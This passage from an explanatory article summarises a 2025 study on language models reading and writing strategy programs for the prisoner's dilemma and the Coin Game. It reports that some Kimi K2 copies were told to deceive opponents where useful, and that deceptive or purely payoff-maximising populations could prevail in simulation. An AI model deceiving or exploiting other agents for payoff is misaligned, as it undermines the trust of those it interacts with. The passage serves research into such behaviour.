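Language models can now write and analyse such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced every name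 in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies submitted a program, and the two programs read each other's code and played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each copy could see its opponent's last one. Some copies were told only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where this helped.

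The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated dilemma they also became simpler, and settled on variants of tit for tat that responded to the opponent's past moves. The models still adapted to each other, and after the first stage only about 10 per cent of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the models did most of this adapting when they rewrote their programs between stages, and left less of it to the programs during play.

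With ten rounds to play, a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether language models would find something like FairBot in a one-round dilemma, where there is no history to respond to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which each type of player became more common when it earned more than the average. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, and the starting mix determined which prevailed. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the players who simply maximised their payoff took over.
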